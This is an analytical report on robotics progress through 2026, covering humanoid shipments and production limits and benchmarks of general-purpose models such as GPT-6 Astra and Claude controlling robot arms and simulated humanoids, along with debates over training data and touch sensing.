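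Speed estimates may also be unreliable. Rivière and Denain describe a Figure humanoid that sorted packages for an hour with about 95% accuracy and took roughly four times as long as an average worker. Figure's *Scaling Helix* gives the time per package as 4.05 seconds. If both numbers refer to the same level of performance, an average worker would handle about one package per second, which is hard to believe. In the example above, a robot that took only twice as long as the person would break even at 87% success rather than 93%.

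The assumption of $5 an hour also suits a busy robot much better than one that sits idle most of the day. Rivière and Denain put the cost of Figure's current humanoid at $130,000. Over three years, that comes to about $6 an hour if the robot works 20 hours a day and about $119 an hour if it works one hour a day, before electricity and repairs. 1X, a maker of home robots, rents out its Neo for $500 a month, or roughly $16 an hour for a household that uses it an hour a day.

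Households may judge robots differently from warehouses. A robot that takes half an hour to do the laundry still saves its owner time, as Rivière and Denain point out, and the owner isn't paying for it by the minute. Slowness therefore matters less at home than at work, but unreliability may matter more, because the customer has to fix whatever goes wrong.

### Where the humanoids go

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, accounted for about three-quarters of those shipments. Counterpoint, a market research firm, expects shipments to exceed 50,000 for the whole year.

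More than 60% of the robots went to entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The last two categories account for about 4,000 robots in six months. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found a similar pattern, with more than 85% of deployments for performances, education, data collection or guided tours.

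Shipments are therefore poor evidence that humanoids are taking over manual work. A robot that can't pick up a can may still be rented out to dance at a shopping centre. The purchases do show that investors and researchers expect humanoids to become useful, but a buyer would want to check whether that expectation is right. The counts are also uncertain. Counterpoint Research's growth forecast implies about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, while *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports that another firm, Omdia, counted about 13,000.

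Some of the 19% in service and guidance handle objects. Galbot, a Chinese company that shipped more than 1,100 humanoids in the half-year, has robots in pharmacies through a partnership with the delivery company Meituan. Pharmacies are a sensible place to begin because fetching boxed medicine from a shelf is close to warehouse picking, with rigid packages in known positions. Counterpoint Research doesn't report how often the robots succeed or how much help they get, but it describes unattended pharmacies as important places for gathering training data. This suggests that a robot there may be worth having before its work as a shop assistant covers its cost.

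Factory work has a slightly longer record. Fox reports that Figure's previous humanoid handled more than 90,000 components at BMW's plant in South Carolina and contributed to over 30,000 vehicles. That is about three components per vehicle. It was real production work, but a very small part of building a car.

### How fast could production grow?

If a much more reliable robot appeared tomorrow, factories would still have to build it. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, tried to estimate how long that would take. They started from output in 2025 and its recent growth:

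| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 would give about 75 million a year. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure, because a tiny number is easy to double and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Growth may already be slowing a little, since Counterpoint Research's forecast for 2026 corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months.

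Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots able to do most manual tasks arrive at the end of 2027 and that demand for them becomes practically unlimited. They first looked at how production grew in earlier emergencies. When the United States entered the Second World War, annual growth in its fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. In the cases they considered most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase for robots would mean production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

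A closer look at factories and parts led to lower estimates. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the typical humanoid Denain and Rivière describe contains six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Cameras and batteries are much less scarce. Hands with many joints could triple the number of reducers per robot, so it matters economically that Physical Intelligence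 managed most of Holson's September tasks with simple grippers.

Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer production expands aggressively. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. IDC's forecast for 2030 is much lower, at just over 510,000. The two estimates are compatible because IDC did not assume that robots would suddenly become able to do most manual work.

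Making ten million humanoids a year would at first replace only a small part of the world's manual labour. A robot that works 20 hours every day works as many hours as three and a half people with 40-hour weeks. If it is four times slower than they are, it does a little less than one person's work. A year's output of 10 million robots would then do the work of about 9 million people, whereas billions of people do physical work. Faster robots would do proportionally more. Later on, robots that help build more robots would also increase the total, an effect that Denain and Rivière mostly leave out.

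Limits on production do much less to protect workers in a single occupation. By the same arithmetic, the 500,000 humanoids a year that current reducer production could support would do the work of about 440,000 people. Many jobs also don't need a humanoid. Vulcan, for example, is a stationary arm, and manufacturers worldwide already make 570,000 robotic arms a year.

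## What does it show when a general-purpose model controls a robot?

Almost every robot discussed so far ran on software that somebody built or trained to control robots. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also connected robots to general-purpose models, which are large language or multimodal models built for broad use such as writing, coding and interpreting images. Success here could be much better evidence for claim A, that AI is becoming more capable in general, because the model presumably had no training on the task. (In the earlier Bayesian example, an untrained success counted for far more than a trained one.)

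### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first tested people working with and without Claude. Its *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day contest in August 2025. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own control program, and finally without human steering.

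The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, which was difficult because there are many possible methods and a lot of wrong information online. The other team believed some of that information, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

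The contest involved only two teams, and all eight people normally used Claude every day, so it is weak evidence of how much Claude would help anyone else. The sequel is more relevant to claim A because Claude worked without a human team. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot on its own. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 needed 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both teams had completed. Those tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

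Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and tried to knock it back to the start, but had too little control to succeed. The tasks it did quickly were programming tasks, such as reading a sensor or detecting the ball in an image, and none required working out how the legs should move. The experiment is therefore better evidence about coding than about physical skill. It does show that a model can apply its coding ability to equipment that its predecessor could not handle. Ilie and colleagues write that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they attribute the improvement to general scaling.

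### Moving an arm one command at a time

A month later, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested what happens when models have to produce the movements themselves. They compared four ways of connecting a model to a robot. The model could choose every movement directly, write a program to control the robot, give instructions to a previously trained policy, or train a new policy by reinforcement learning.

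In the direct tests, as in many simulated benchmarks, the simulator paused while the model chose its next command. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Without the pause, the robot would have fallen over before the second command arrived.

Even with the pause, no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. On kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove, the best model with direct control, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts, and several models never succeeded. On ten of the tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the gripper camera's image and find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. This suggests that much of its difficulty had been in working out where things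 were.

The language models did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a VLA trained for this kind of task. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But MolmoAct did better still without supervision, because the language models kept overriding good suggestions. Berman and colleagues then invented three tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Mythos Preview was the only supervisor to solve a significant portion of these. That result is more relevant to claim A than the higher scores on the familiar tasks, because the VLA could not have produced it alone.

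As of July 2026, then, general-purpose models had some physical skill, but specialised models were far ahead of them.

### GPT-6 Astra against specialised models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a model for computer use, software engineering, science and other professional work (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Astra reviewed each attempt before starting the next. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the results after five tries as astonishingly good.

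Painting suits a slow model because the paper doesn't move and a stroke a few millimetres off still looks like part of a bridge. Simonian also chose the task and works for the company that sells the model. Outsiders soon ran more informative tests.

Robocurve, an independent evaluator, connected Astra to two real robot arms. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra received three camera views and returned the position each gripper should move to, and conventional software calculated the joint angles. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it to the slot, but failed in the last few millimetres. With 20 attempts per task, the 95% confidence intervals for Astra's success rates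 are wide (about 75% to 99.9% for the block and 1% to 32% for the puzzle piece), but they don't overlap.

The largest comparison with specialised models used RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark in which a two-armed robot attempts 42 tasks. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Astra 50 attempts at each task. Astra controlled the robot without an intermediate trained policy. Its average success rate was 22.48%, higher than that of any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. Williams notes that Astra held first place only briefly.

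Astra did very well on some tasks that defeated every specialised policy, and very badly on others that they handled easily:

| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Sort objects according to a verbal instruction | 30% | 0.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
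| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |

Astra surely knows how to play tic-tac-toe, so it probably failed at moving the pieces rather than choosing the moves. In a mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues saw it pick the right tile, but it never completed the task. The best policy completed it 90% of the time.

Astra's first place also depended on how RoboDojo calculates its average, which gives equal weight to five groups of tasks. In the open-ended group, Astra succeeded at 31% of tasks, compared with 2% for DM0.5. On the average of the other four groups, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. Calling Astra "the best robot model" was therefore misleading, even in the week when it ranked first.

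The comparison wasn't quite equal either, because Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a written description of each task and its scoring, and nobody reran the specialised policies with that text. But GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had the same text and controls and succeeded only 0.88% of the time, so the extra text can't account for Astra's result.

Nvidia's RoboLab benchmark, introduced in April (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026, *RoboLab*), is a better test of transfer because it provides no training data for its tasks. The specialised models, like Astra, have to rely on what they learned elsewhere. Nvidia ran Astra on all 120 tasks in October. An agent running Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, while specialised models on the same leaderboard reached 51.0% (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). The 74.8% result depended on a setup using Codex, OpenAI's coding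 agent. When Astra output movements directly, it scored 66.3%, still well above the specialised models (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*).

These two benchmarks suggest that specialised models still have a large advantage on precise movements they were trained on. The general-purpose model is now ahead on tasks that none of the models were trained on and that mostly involve recognising objects and putting them in the right places.

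A general-purpose model and a specialized robot model can do better together than either does alone. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested Astra on ten RoboDojo tasks, with five attempts at each. Astra alone succeeded in 26% of attempts. When it supervised a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for RoboDojo, the pair succeeded in 48%, although published results suggest that π0.5 alone would manage only about 16% on these tasks. Astra intervened in about one movement in seven. Two months earlier, MolmoAct had done worse when Claude models supervised it. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Galbot chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 did badly, which left more room for a supervisor to help. On ten simpler RoboLab tasks, Astra did slightly better alone, with 49 successes in 50 attempts against 46 for the pair.

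Results on real hardware were less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues halted their real-robot tests after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements. Some damaged equipment, but none injured anyone. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra reliably picked up and placed objects with real arms but succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall. It failed every attempt at some tasks that required careful alignment.

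### A simulated humanoid

A robot arm on a table is fairly easy to control. In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran a harder test, AA-Robotics-Sim, the successor to its October preview with physical arms. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes how models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms, with different lighting, layouts and task details.

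GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. The other models also reached the walking goal in every attempt. On the other six tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts, or 35%.

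The models did worst at laundry. The robot had to move clothes from a chair into a washing machine, and no attempt ended with a single item inside. Loading a dish into a dishwasher went almost as badly, with five successes in 90 attempts across all the models. A robot that can play a new tune from a written melody but can't load a washing machine has a strange mix of abilities by human standards, but the mix fits Moravec's observation that machines often struggle with physical tasks people find easy. The piano and the abacus have rigid parts in fixed places, so most of the difficulty is in working out which one to push, whereas a heap of clothes changes shape whenever the hand touches it.

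### How much depends on the connection

The same model can look capable or hopeless depending on what information it gets and what commands it may give. Zhou and colleagues measured this for several kinds of information:

| What they added for GPT-6 Astra | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A map showing the distance to every visible surface | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Demonstrations as images, written steps and recorded movements | 64% | 86% |
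| Touch readings as pictures | 14% | 30% |
| Touch readings as written numbers | 14% | 50% |

Each comparison used only four or five tasks, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the last two rows use data from the same sensor, and Astra did better with the force readings as text than as an image. This suggests that it was reasoning about contact in words and numbers.

A team at Tsinghua University also tested Astra on touch tasks from UniVTAC and reported much higher scores. 徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, writes that Astra averaged 93.8% with touch and 76.3% with vision alone. The other group's result with vision alone was 14%. The Tsinghua team gave Astra a few demonstrations and tested a different selection of tasks, which may explain much of the gap.

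Demonstrations don't always help. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example from a different layout of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, or to 12.9% when the example was in text. One reason they suggest is that an example adds little when the model already knows what to do but fails because it isn't precise enough. This could explain why their result differs from that of Zhou and colleagues, whose tasks were easier.

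GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, a Chinese general-purpose model, had the same controls as Astra on RoboDojo and succeeded less than 2% of the time, which suggests that Astra's skill doesn't come from the engineering alone. But a failure may only show that the model was poorly connected to the robot, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the model could see and do. Comparisons between models, or between years, need to keep the connection fixed.

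### Four hours to put away a pen

Delay is the most obvious practical limit. In Galbot's walking test, Astra took an average of 40 seconds per call and needed 250 calls for 30 seconds of movement, so the simulator was paused for about two and three-quarter hours. Nvidia measured an average of 18.56 seconds per call for direct arm control, according to 徐. Both are far too slow for catching a falling object or picking an item off a moving belt. Many jobs don't require fast reactions, but the delay can be too long even for those. Chen Boyuan, the founder of a Chinese AI company, tried using GPT-6 to pick up a cup with a gripper and found that it could take 40 minutes to an hour.

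Cost is as large a problem. In tests led by the Chinese company SenseTime, putting a pen into a pen holder took Astra more than four hours and cost $55. A person earning $30 an hour does it in perhaps five seconds, for about four cents in wages. Astra therefore cost more than a thousand times as much, though three tenfold price cuts would make the costs roughly equal.

Supervision uses fewer tokens (the small units of text and image data that models process) than direct control, but it is still expensive. Galbot's 50 direct attempts on RoboDojo used 1.132 billion tokens and succeeded 13 times, or about 87 million tokens per success. The combination with π0.5 used 625 million tokens and succeeded 24 times, or about 26 million per success. In Nvidia's tests, one attempt under Astra's supervision still cost $17.72, which is far too much for a task like folding a towel.

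Faster and cheaper models would not necessarily solve the problem of fine contact. Astra succeeded at 11.1% of the tasks in a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, which are easy to understand but require the gripper to move and turn precisely. On RoboDojo's precision tasks it managed 4%. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this reflects poor physical understanding, poor vision or the limits of the controls they gave it. The cause matters for forecasts because better cameras or touch sensors could fix the last two without a better model.

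### Where did the skill come from?

How strongly these results support claim A depends on why Astra became so much better than earlier models. One explanation is that models apply what they know to more fields as developers scale them up. Even if that improvement is gradual, it could produce the jump from 0.88% for GPT-5.5 to 22.48% for Astra because, as with Figure's tidying robots, a moderate gain at each step can multiply the success rate for a whole task. Over ten independent steps, raising the success rate for each step from 62% to 86% would produce about the same jump.

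Another explanation, with more specific evidence, is better spatial reasoning. OpenAI's launch videos included 3D models that Astra had made, among them a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. Making these models involves no robot, and Astra's ability to do it improved in the same release as its robot control. Zhou and colleagues also asked Astra to use ordinary camera images to estimate how far away objects were. In three examples, its average error was between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres. An error of that size hardly matters when dropping a block into a bowl but is too large for fitting a puzzle piece into a slot, so it would explain Robocurve's two results rather well.

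Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion. When Berman and colleagues replaced camera images with written descriptions of the scene, older Claude models performed better, but two of the newer ones performed slightly worse. The images evidently gave those two models spatial information that the descriptions left out.

That doesn't explain where the spatial reasoning came from. 徐 found two theories in the Chinese robotics industry. One is that OpenAI paid large numbers of people to produce and label 3D data. The other is that the ability is a by-product of learning to code, because models practise by building and testing things in virtual environments. The coding theory would be stronger evidence for claim A, since training on one kind of work would have produced skill in another. The 3D data theory would be closer to ordinary training, though labelled 3D data is still very different from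 instructions for moving a gripper.

The least exciting explanation for Astra's improvement is that OpenAI trained it on robot recordings without saying so. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) reports that about 100 people were collecting robot data in three shifts at OpenAI's San Francisco laboratory early in the year. Even a modest number of recordings that pair images with gripper positions might teach a model to convert one into the other, which is roughly the skill that improved in Astra.

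There are some reasons to doubt that Astra's skill comes mainly from training on robot recordings. Such recordings should help most with grasping, inserting and coordinating two arms, which are the things Astra does worst. It also adapts to controls that no recording would contain. Zhang and colleagues secretly reversed the directions of its movement commands for eight pickup tasks that it could normally do, and it still completed four. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 8 times out of 20 in the block test, which suggests that the skill isn't unique to one company's data. OpenAI also changed its plans for robotics after seeing what Astra could do, which would be odd if it had trained the model to control robots. Better spatial reasoning seems the most likely main cause, perhaps with some help from robot data. OpenAI could settle the question by describing what went into the training.

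### Robots as tools for language models

In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the computer scientist Phillip Isola says he thinks the important change may be in how quickly robots acquire intelligence. He compares a robot to a calculator or a web browser, a tool that a language model can use. Today, engineers usually adapt a model to each type of robot and run it on the machine itself, which takes a lot of work. A language model runs in a data centre and doesn't need a separate version for each type of robot. Any robot with an internet connection could therefore become more capable after a software update, without new sensors or chips.

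This argument bears more on claim B, that machines will soon take over particular manual jobs, than on claim A. If Isola is right, the number of robots already in use matters more than the number of new humanoids, and automation could spread faster than robot factories can grow. But he concedes that dedicated systems still perform far better, and that delay and reliability remain problems. O'Shei adds that factories can't accept a robot that stops working when its connection fails. He also cites Russ Tedrake's point that companies on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce.

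The researchers Williams interviewed disagreed about how much of robot control general-purpose models will take over. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will "just take over everything", because it reacts too slowly and is too large to run on a robot. They disagree less than it seems, since Zhang was talking about what is possible and Shen mostly about Astra as it is. Haoxiang You of Yale said that Astra was "not very useful" yet but had shocked people. 徐 mentions an informal survey of more than 100 researchers at a robotics conference, in which about a third thought robotics research was over, while the largest group regarded the models as useful tools.

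OpenAI has acted on a view close to Zhang's. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported on 13 November that the company had dissolved its separate robotics team, moving the researchers into its main research group and the hardware and applied staff into its general product organisation. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's researchers had begun the year expecting to build robotics on video-generating models such as Sora. General-purpose models then turned out to work on robots directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* fits this account of the original plan, since it traces the robotics team to OpenAI's research on simulating the world. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, interpreted the reorganisation as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

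A company's reorganisation is some evidence of what its staff believe, and OpenAI's staff know more than outsiders about Astra and its successors. But OpenAI's financial pressures weaken that evidence. The company was losing billions of dollars a quarter, was preparing for a possible stock market listing and had already dropped other projects, including Sora. It also doesn't seem to be abandoning robots. It still plans to show a humanoid in 2027, and *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer pointed to 15 open robotics jobs after the news broke.

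### Which way the inference runs

The 2026 results support claim A because the models' skill at controlling robots seems to have come from general progress. Developers improved the models for coding, science and computer use, and the models also got better at controlling robots. Robot tests are therefore a useful check on whether a model's abilities extend beyond the tasks its developers targeted.

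Progress in robotics does not necessarily make AI more capable in general. A specialised policy that learned to insert tubes perfectly would beat Astra on that task, but this would not be evidence of ability in mathematics or law. Giving Astra's robot a better hand would not make Astra a better scientist either. The failures at laundry are likewise poor evidence that general progress has stalled, because a model can improve greatly at research or programming while still being unable to put a sock in a washing machine.

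How much the results should change someone's mind also depends on what they already believed. By September 2026, Astra had already helped solve open problems in mathematics, so few people needed the robot arm results to convince them that general-purpose models were improving. The results added evidence that the improvement extended to spatial tasks in the physical world, where many researchers had expected language models to remain weak. People who were sceptical for that reason should change their minds more than people whose doubts were about speed, cost or touch.

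Robot skill could still contribute to general ability in ways these studies did not test. Mitchell's argument that intelligence depends on having a body gives some reason to expect that it does. A company could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, and comparing them on tasks unrelated to robots.

Without such a comparison, the next results from OpenAI will be harder to interpret than Astra's. OpenAI's robotics researchers now work alongside the people who train its general-purpose models, and their recordings may well be used in that training. If a future GPT model loads the washing machine, outsiders will have more reason to suspect that it was trained on that kind of task.

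## How fast is manipulation improving, and can the trend be extended?

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts in a test with a real two-armed robot, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF ran the test, which repeats each of 16 tasks 30 times. With 480 attempts per model, the difference can't be due to luck. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

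If the success rate kept doubling every two months, it would reach 82% in January and 165% in March. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so progress on this test has to slow down soon. To forecast progress in manipulation more generally, we need some idea of what has been driving the improvement.

### Little computing power and little data

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest robot manipulation models typically used about 1% of the training compute of leading AI models in other fields. It collected 26 models that developers had tested on real manipulation tasks, kept those that ranked among the five largest of their time, and compared their trend with the trend for leading models in other fields. The estimated gap was about 100-fold in August 2025, or about 20-fold at the upper end of the 90% interval for manipulation models.

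Even 1% overstates the computing used for robot-specific training, because Epoch AI counted all the training behind any part of a model that affects the robot's actions, including its language component's training on web data. The largest robot-specific training run, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, took about 10²³ operations. Training Grok 4, a general-purpose model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as many.

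Many of the best manipulation systems come from companies that also train much larger models, so these companies could have used more computing power if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of robot data is a key constraint, but it relies partly on private correspondence with experts, which outsiders can't check. If the shortage eased, developers could quickly use far more computing power, and robots might improve faster than they have so far.

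The roboticist Ken Goldberg described the shortage of robot training data in 2025 as a 100,000-year data gap, because a person would need about that long to read the text that trains a large language model. One of the largest robot datasets in 2026 held 500,000 hours of recordings, or about 57 years. Figure's collection of household recordings was growing by about 2,100 years of recordings per year. At that rate it would take 48 years to reach 100,000 years of data, but if the rate doubled every year, it would take less than six. These figures only give a sense of scale, because no one has measured how much a robot learns from an hour of video compared with what a language model learns from an hour of text.

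### From 64% to 99%

The 500,000 hours belong to Generalist, the startup whose robot took a phone out of its box. Its results are the most cited evidence that more data makes robots better. In November 2025 it released GEN-0, trained on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, and reported that performance improved predictably with more data and computing power. Generalist says GEN-1, released in April 2026, raised the average success rate on a set of tasks from 64% to 99%. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) and 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* repeat these numbers, but both got them from Generalist.

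Failures fell from 36 to 1 in 100 attempts while the amount of data roughly doubled, but doubling the data again may not have a similar effect. Generalist gave GEN-1 further training on the tasks it was tested on, and 极客公园 describes those tasks as simple. Generalist also reports that GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. If those 86 were a fair sample, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 96.6%, but the company may have reported its longest run.

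Another startup, Sunday, reached a similar figure with a similar method. Clark, in *Import AI 466*, reports that Sunday's ACT-2 model folded 778 garments of nine types with a 99.1% success rate, which implies about seven failures. Sunday first trained a large model on broad data, then improved it with a small amount of data from its own premises. The company says the gains carried over to unfamiliar homes.

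For laundry folding, these results support claim B, that machines will soon take over particular manual work, but they don't show how much effort the next task would take.

### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, two companies claimed that their robots could learn a new task from a single demonstration, without further training. Paxton explains why this would be useful in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026). A demonstration shows where the milk goes and how the owner likes the jars arranged, details that an instruction such as "put away the groceries" leaves out.

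Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second memory. A person performs a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, and the recording goes into that memory. The robot then tries the task. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a model that takes as input a video of a person doing a much longer task, such as potting a plant or making a pancake.

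| | GEN-1.5 | S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task | 3 to 12 seconds | Up to 10 minutes |
| Success after one demonstration | 59% of attempts on ten tasks | 66% of steps on unseen tasks |
| Comparison | 83% after brief training on about 50 demonstrations | 9% of steps for a similar model that got instructions in words |

The two success rates measure different things. Skild AI scored each step separately, and a person intervened after a failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. If steps were independent and the robot had only one try at each, a 66% success rate per step would mean finishing a ten-step task about 1.6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because S1 often retries and Skild AI has released videos of long tasks. The company doesn't report how often the robot finishes a whole task unaided, which a buyer would want to know.

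It is unclear how new the test tasks were to GEN-1.5. Generalist says it did not deliberately include them in the training data, but it also chose them without checking what the data contained. It describes the demonstration as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If a model has been trained on thousands of examples involving jars, the demonstration may only need to show that the current task is to open one. Skild AI says its long tasks were absent from training. If that is right, its result is better evidence of transfer.

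Even so, the data and time needed to teach a robot a new task seem to be falling quickly. Physical Intelligence needed about eight hours of data for the sock task in December 2025. In Skild AI's tests, one video was about as useful as 380 training demonstrations, and the robot began potting a plant 11 minutes after a person started recording. But a conventional model overtook S1 with enough examples, reaching 86% after 2,000. For a workshop that makes forty products in small batches, an adequate robot after 11 minutes could be more useful than a good one after several weeks, if somebody is there to correct it.

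### Can a robot become dexterous without touch?

More data will help less if it is the wrong kind. Companies building humanoid robots hope the robots will learn from video of people at work, much as language models learned from text. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argued in autumn 2025 that this would fail because video leaves out touch.

His argument starts with the three great successes of learning from large datasets: speech recognition, image labelling and language. In each case, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the subject. Speech programs divide sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Image networks check for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, an idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models break text into common pieces of words. People had recorded and transmitted speech,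 pictures and writing for a long time, so they knew what a recording had to preserve, but nobody has comparable experience with recording touch.

Brooks describes how much people depend on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

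That experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws, because the woman did light the match. She had also relied on her fingertips all her life and had no chance to practise without them, whereas a robot that never had a sense of touch might learn to use its cameras instead. But she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, which gave her much more information than a camera would.

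A few months later, Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key in a lock and spread peanut butter on bread, using cameras rather than touch sensors. They also cleaned peanut butter off their own grippers, a task Brooks had picked from Holson's list as an example of what robots couldn't do. Another task was opening a thin plastic bag, and eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* points out that the bag blocks the wrist cameras just when the robot most needs them.

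Brooks was therefore too pessimistic about what vision can do. But the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average, and they used pincer grippers, while his claim was about humanoids that could match human hands. GPT-6 Astra scored 50% with written touch readings and 14% without them, which also suggests that he is right about the value of touch. A fairer test would be to train two robots that differ only in their touch sensors, one with them and one without, on the same tasks and compare them where the cameras can't see the point of contact. If the robot without touch levelled off at 90% while the other reached 99%, Brooks would be right about the cases that matter most to a buyer, even though a video might show both robots succeeding.

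### Would better general-purpose models help robots?

In August 2026, Amelia Michael gave a different reason to distrust trends based on robot data, arguing that progress in robotics was only weakly connected to progress in the leading general-purpose models. Robot models usually contain a small model that identifies objects and interprets instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0, released in 2024, used one with only 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Once such a model can reliably find a cup, a better one adds little, because movement is the hard part. New general-purpose models had therefore rarely made robots much better.

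But Michael thought this could change suddenly if general-purpose models crossed some threshold of capability. They might control robots themselves, or help people train robot models by building more realistic simulators, working out movements from existing videos or inventing better methods. None of this would necessarily require many new robot recordings, so anyone extrapolating from the growth of robot data could predict progress later than it actually happens. She also saw a real possibility that there is no substitute for slow data collection.

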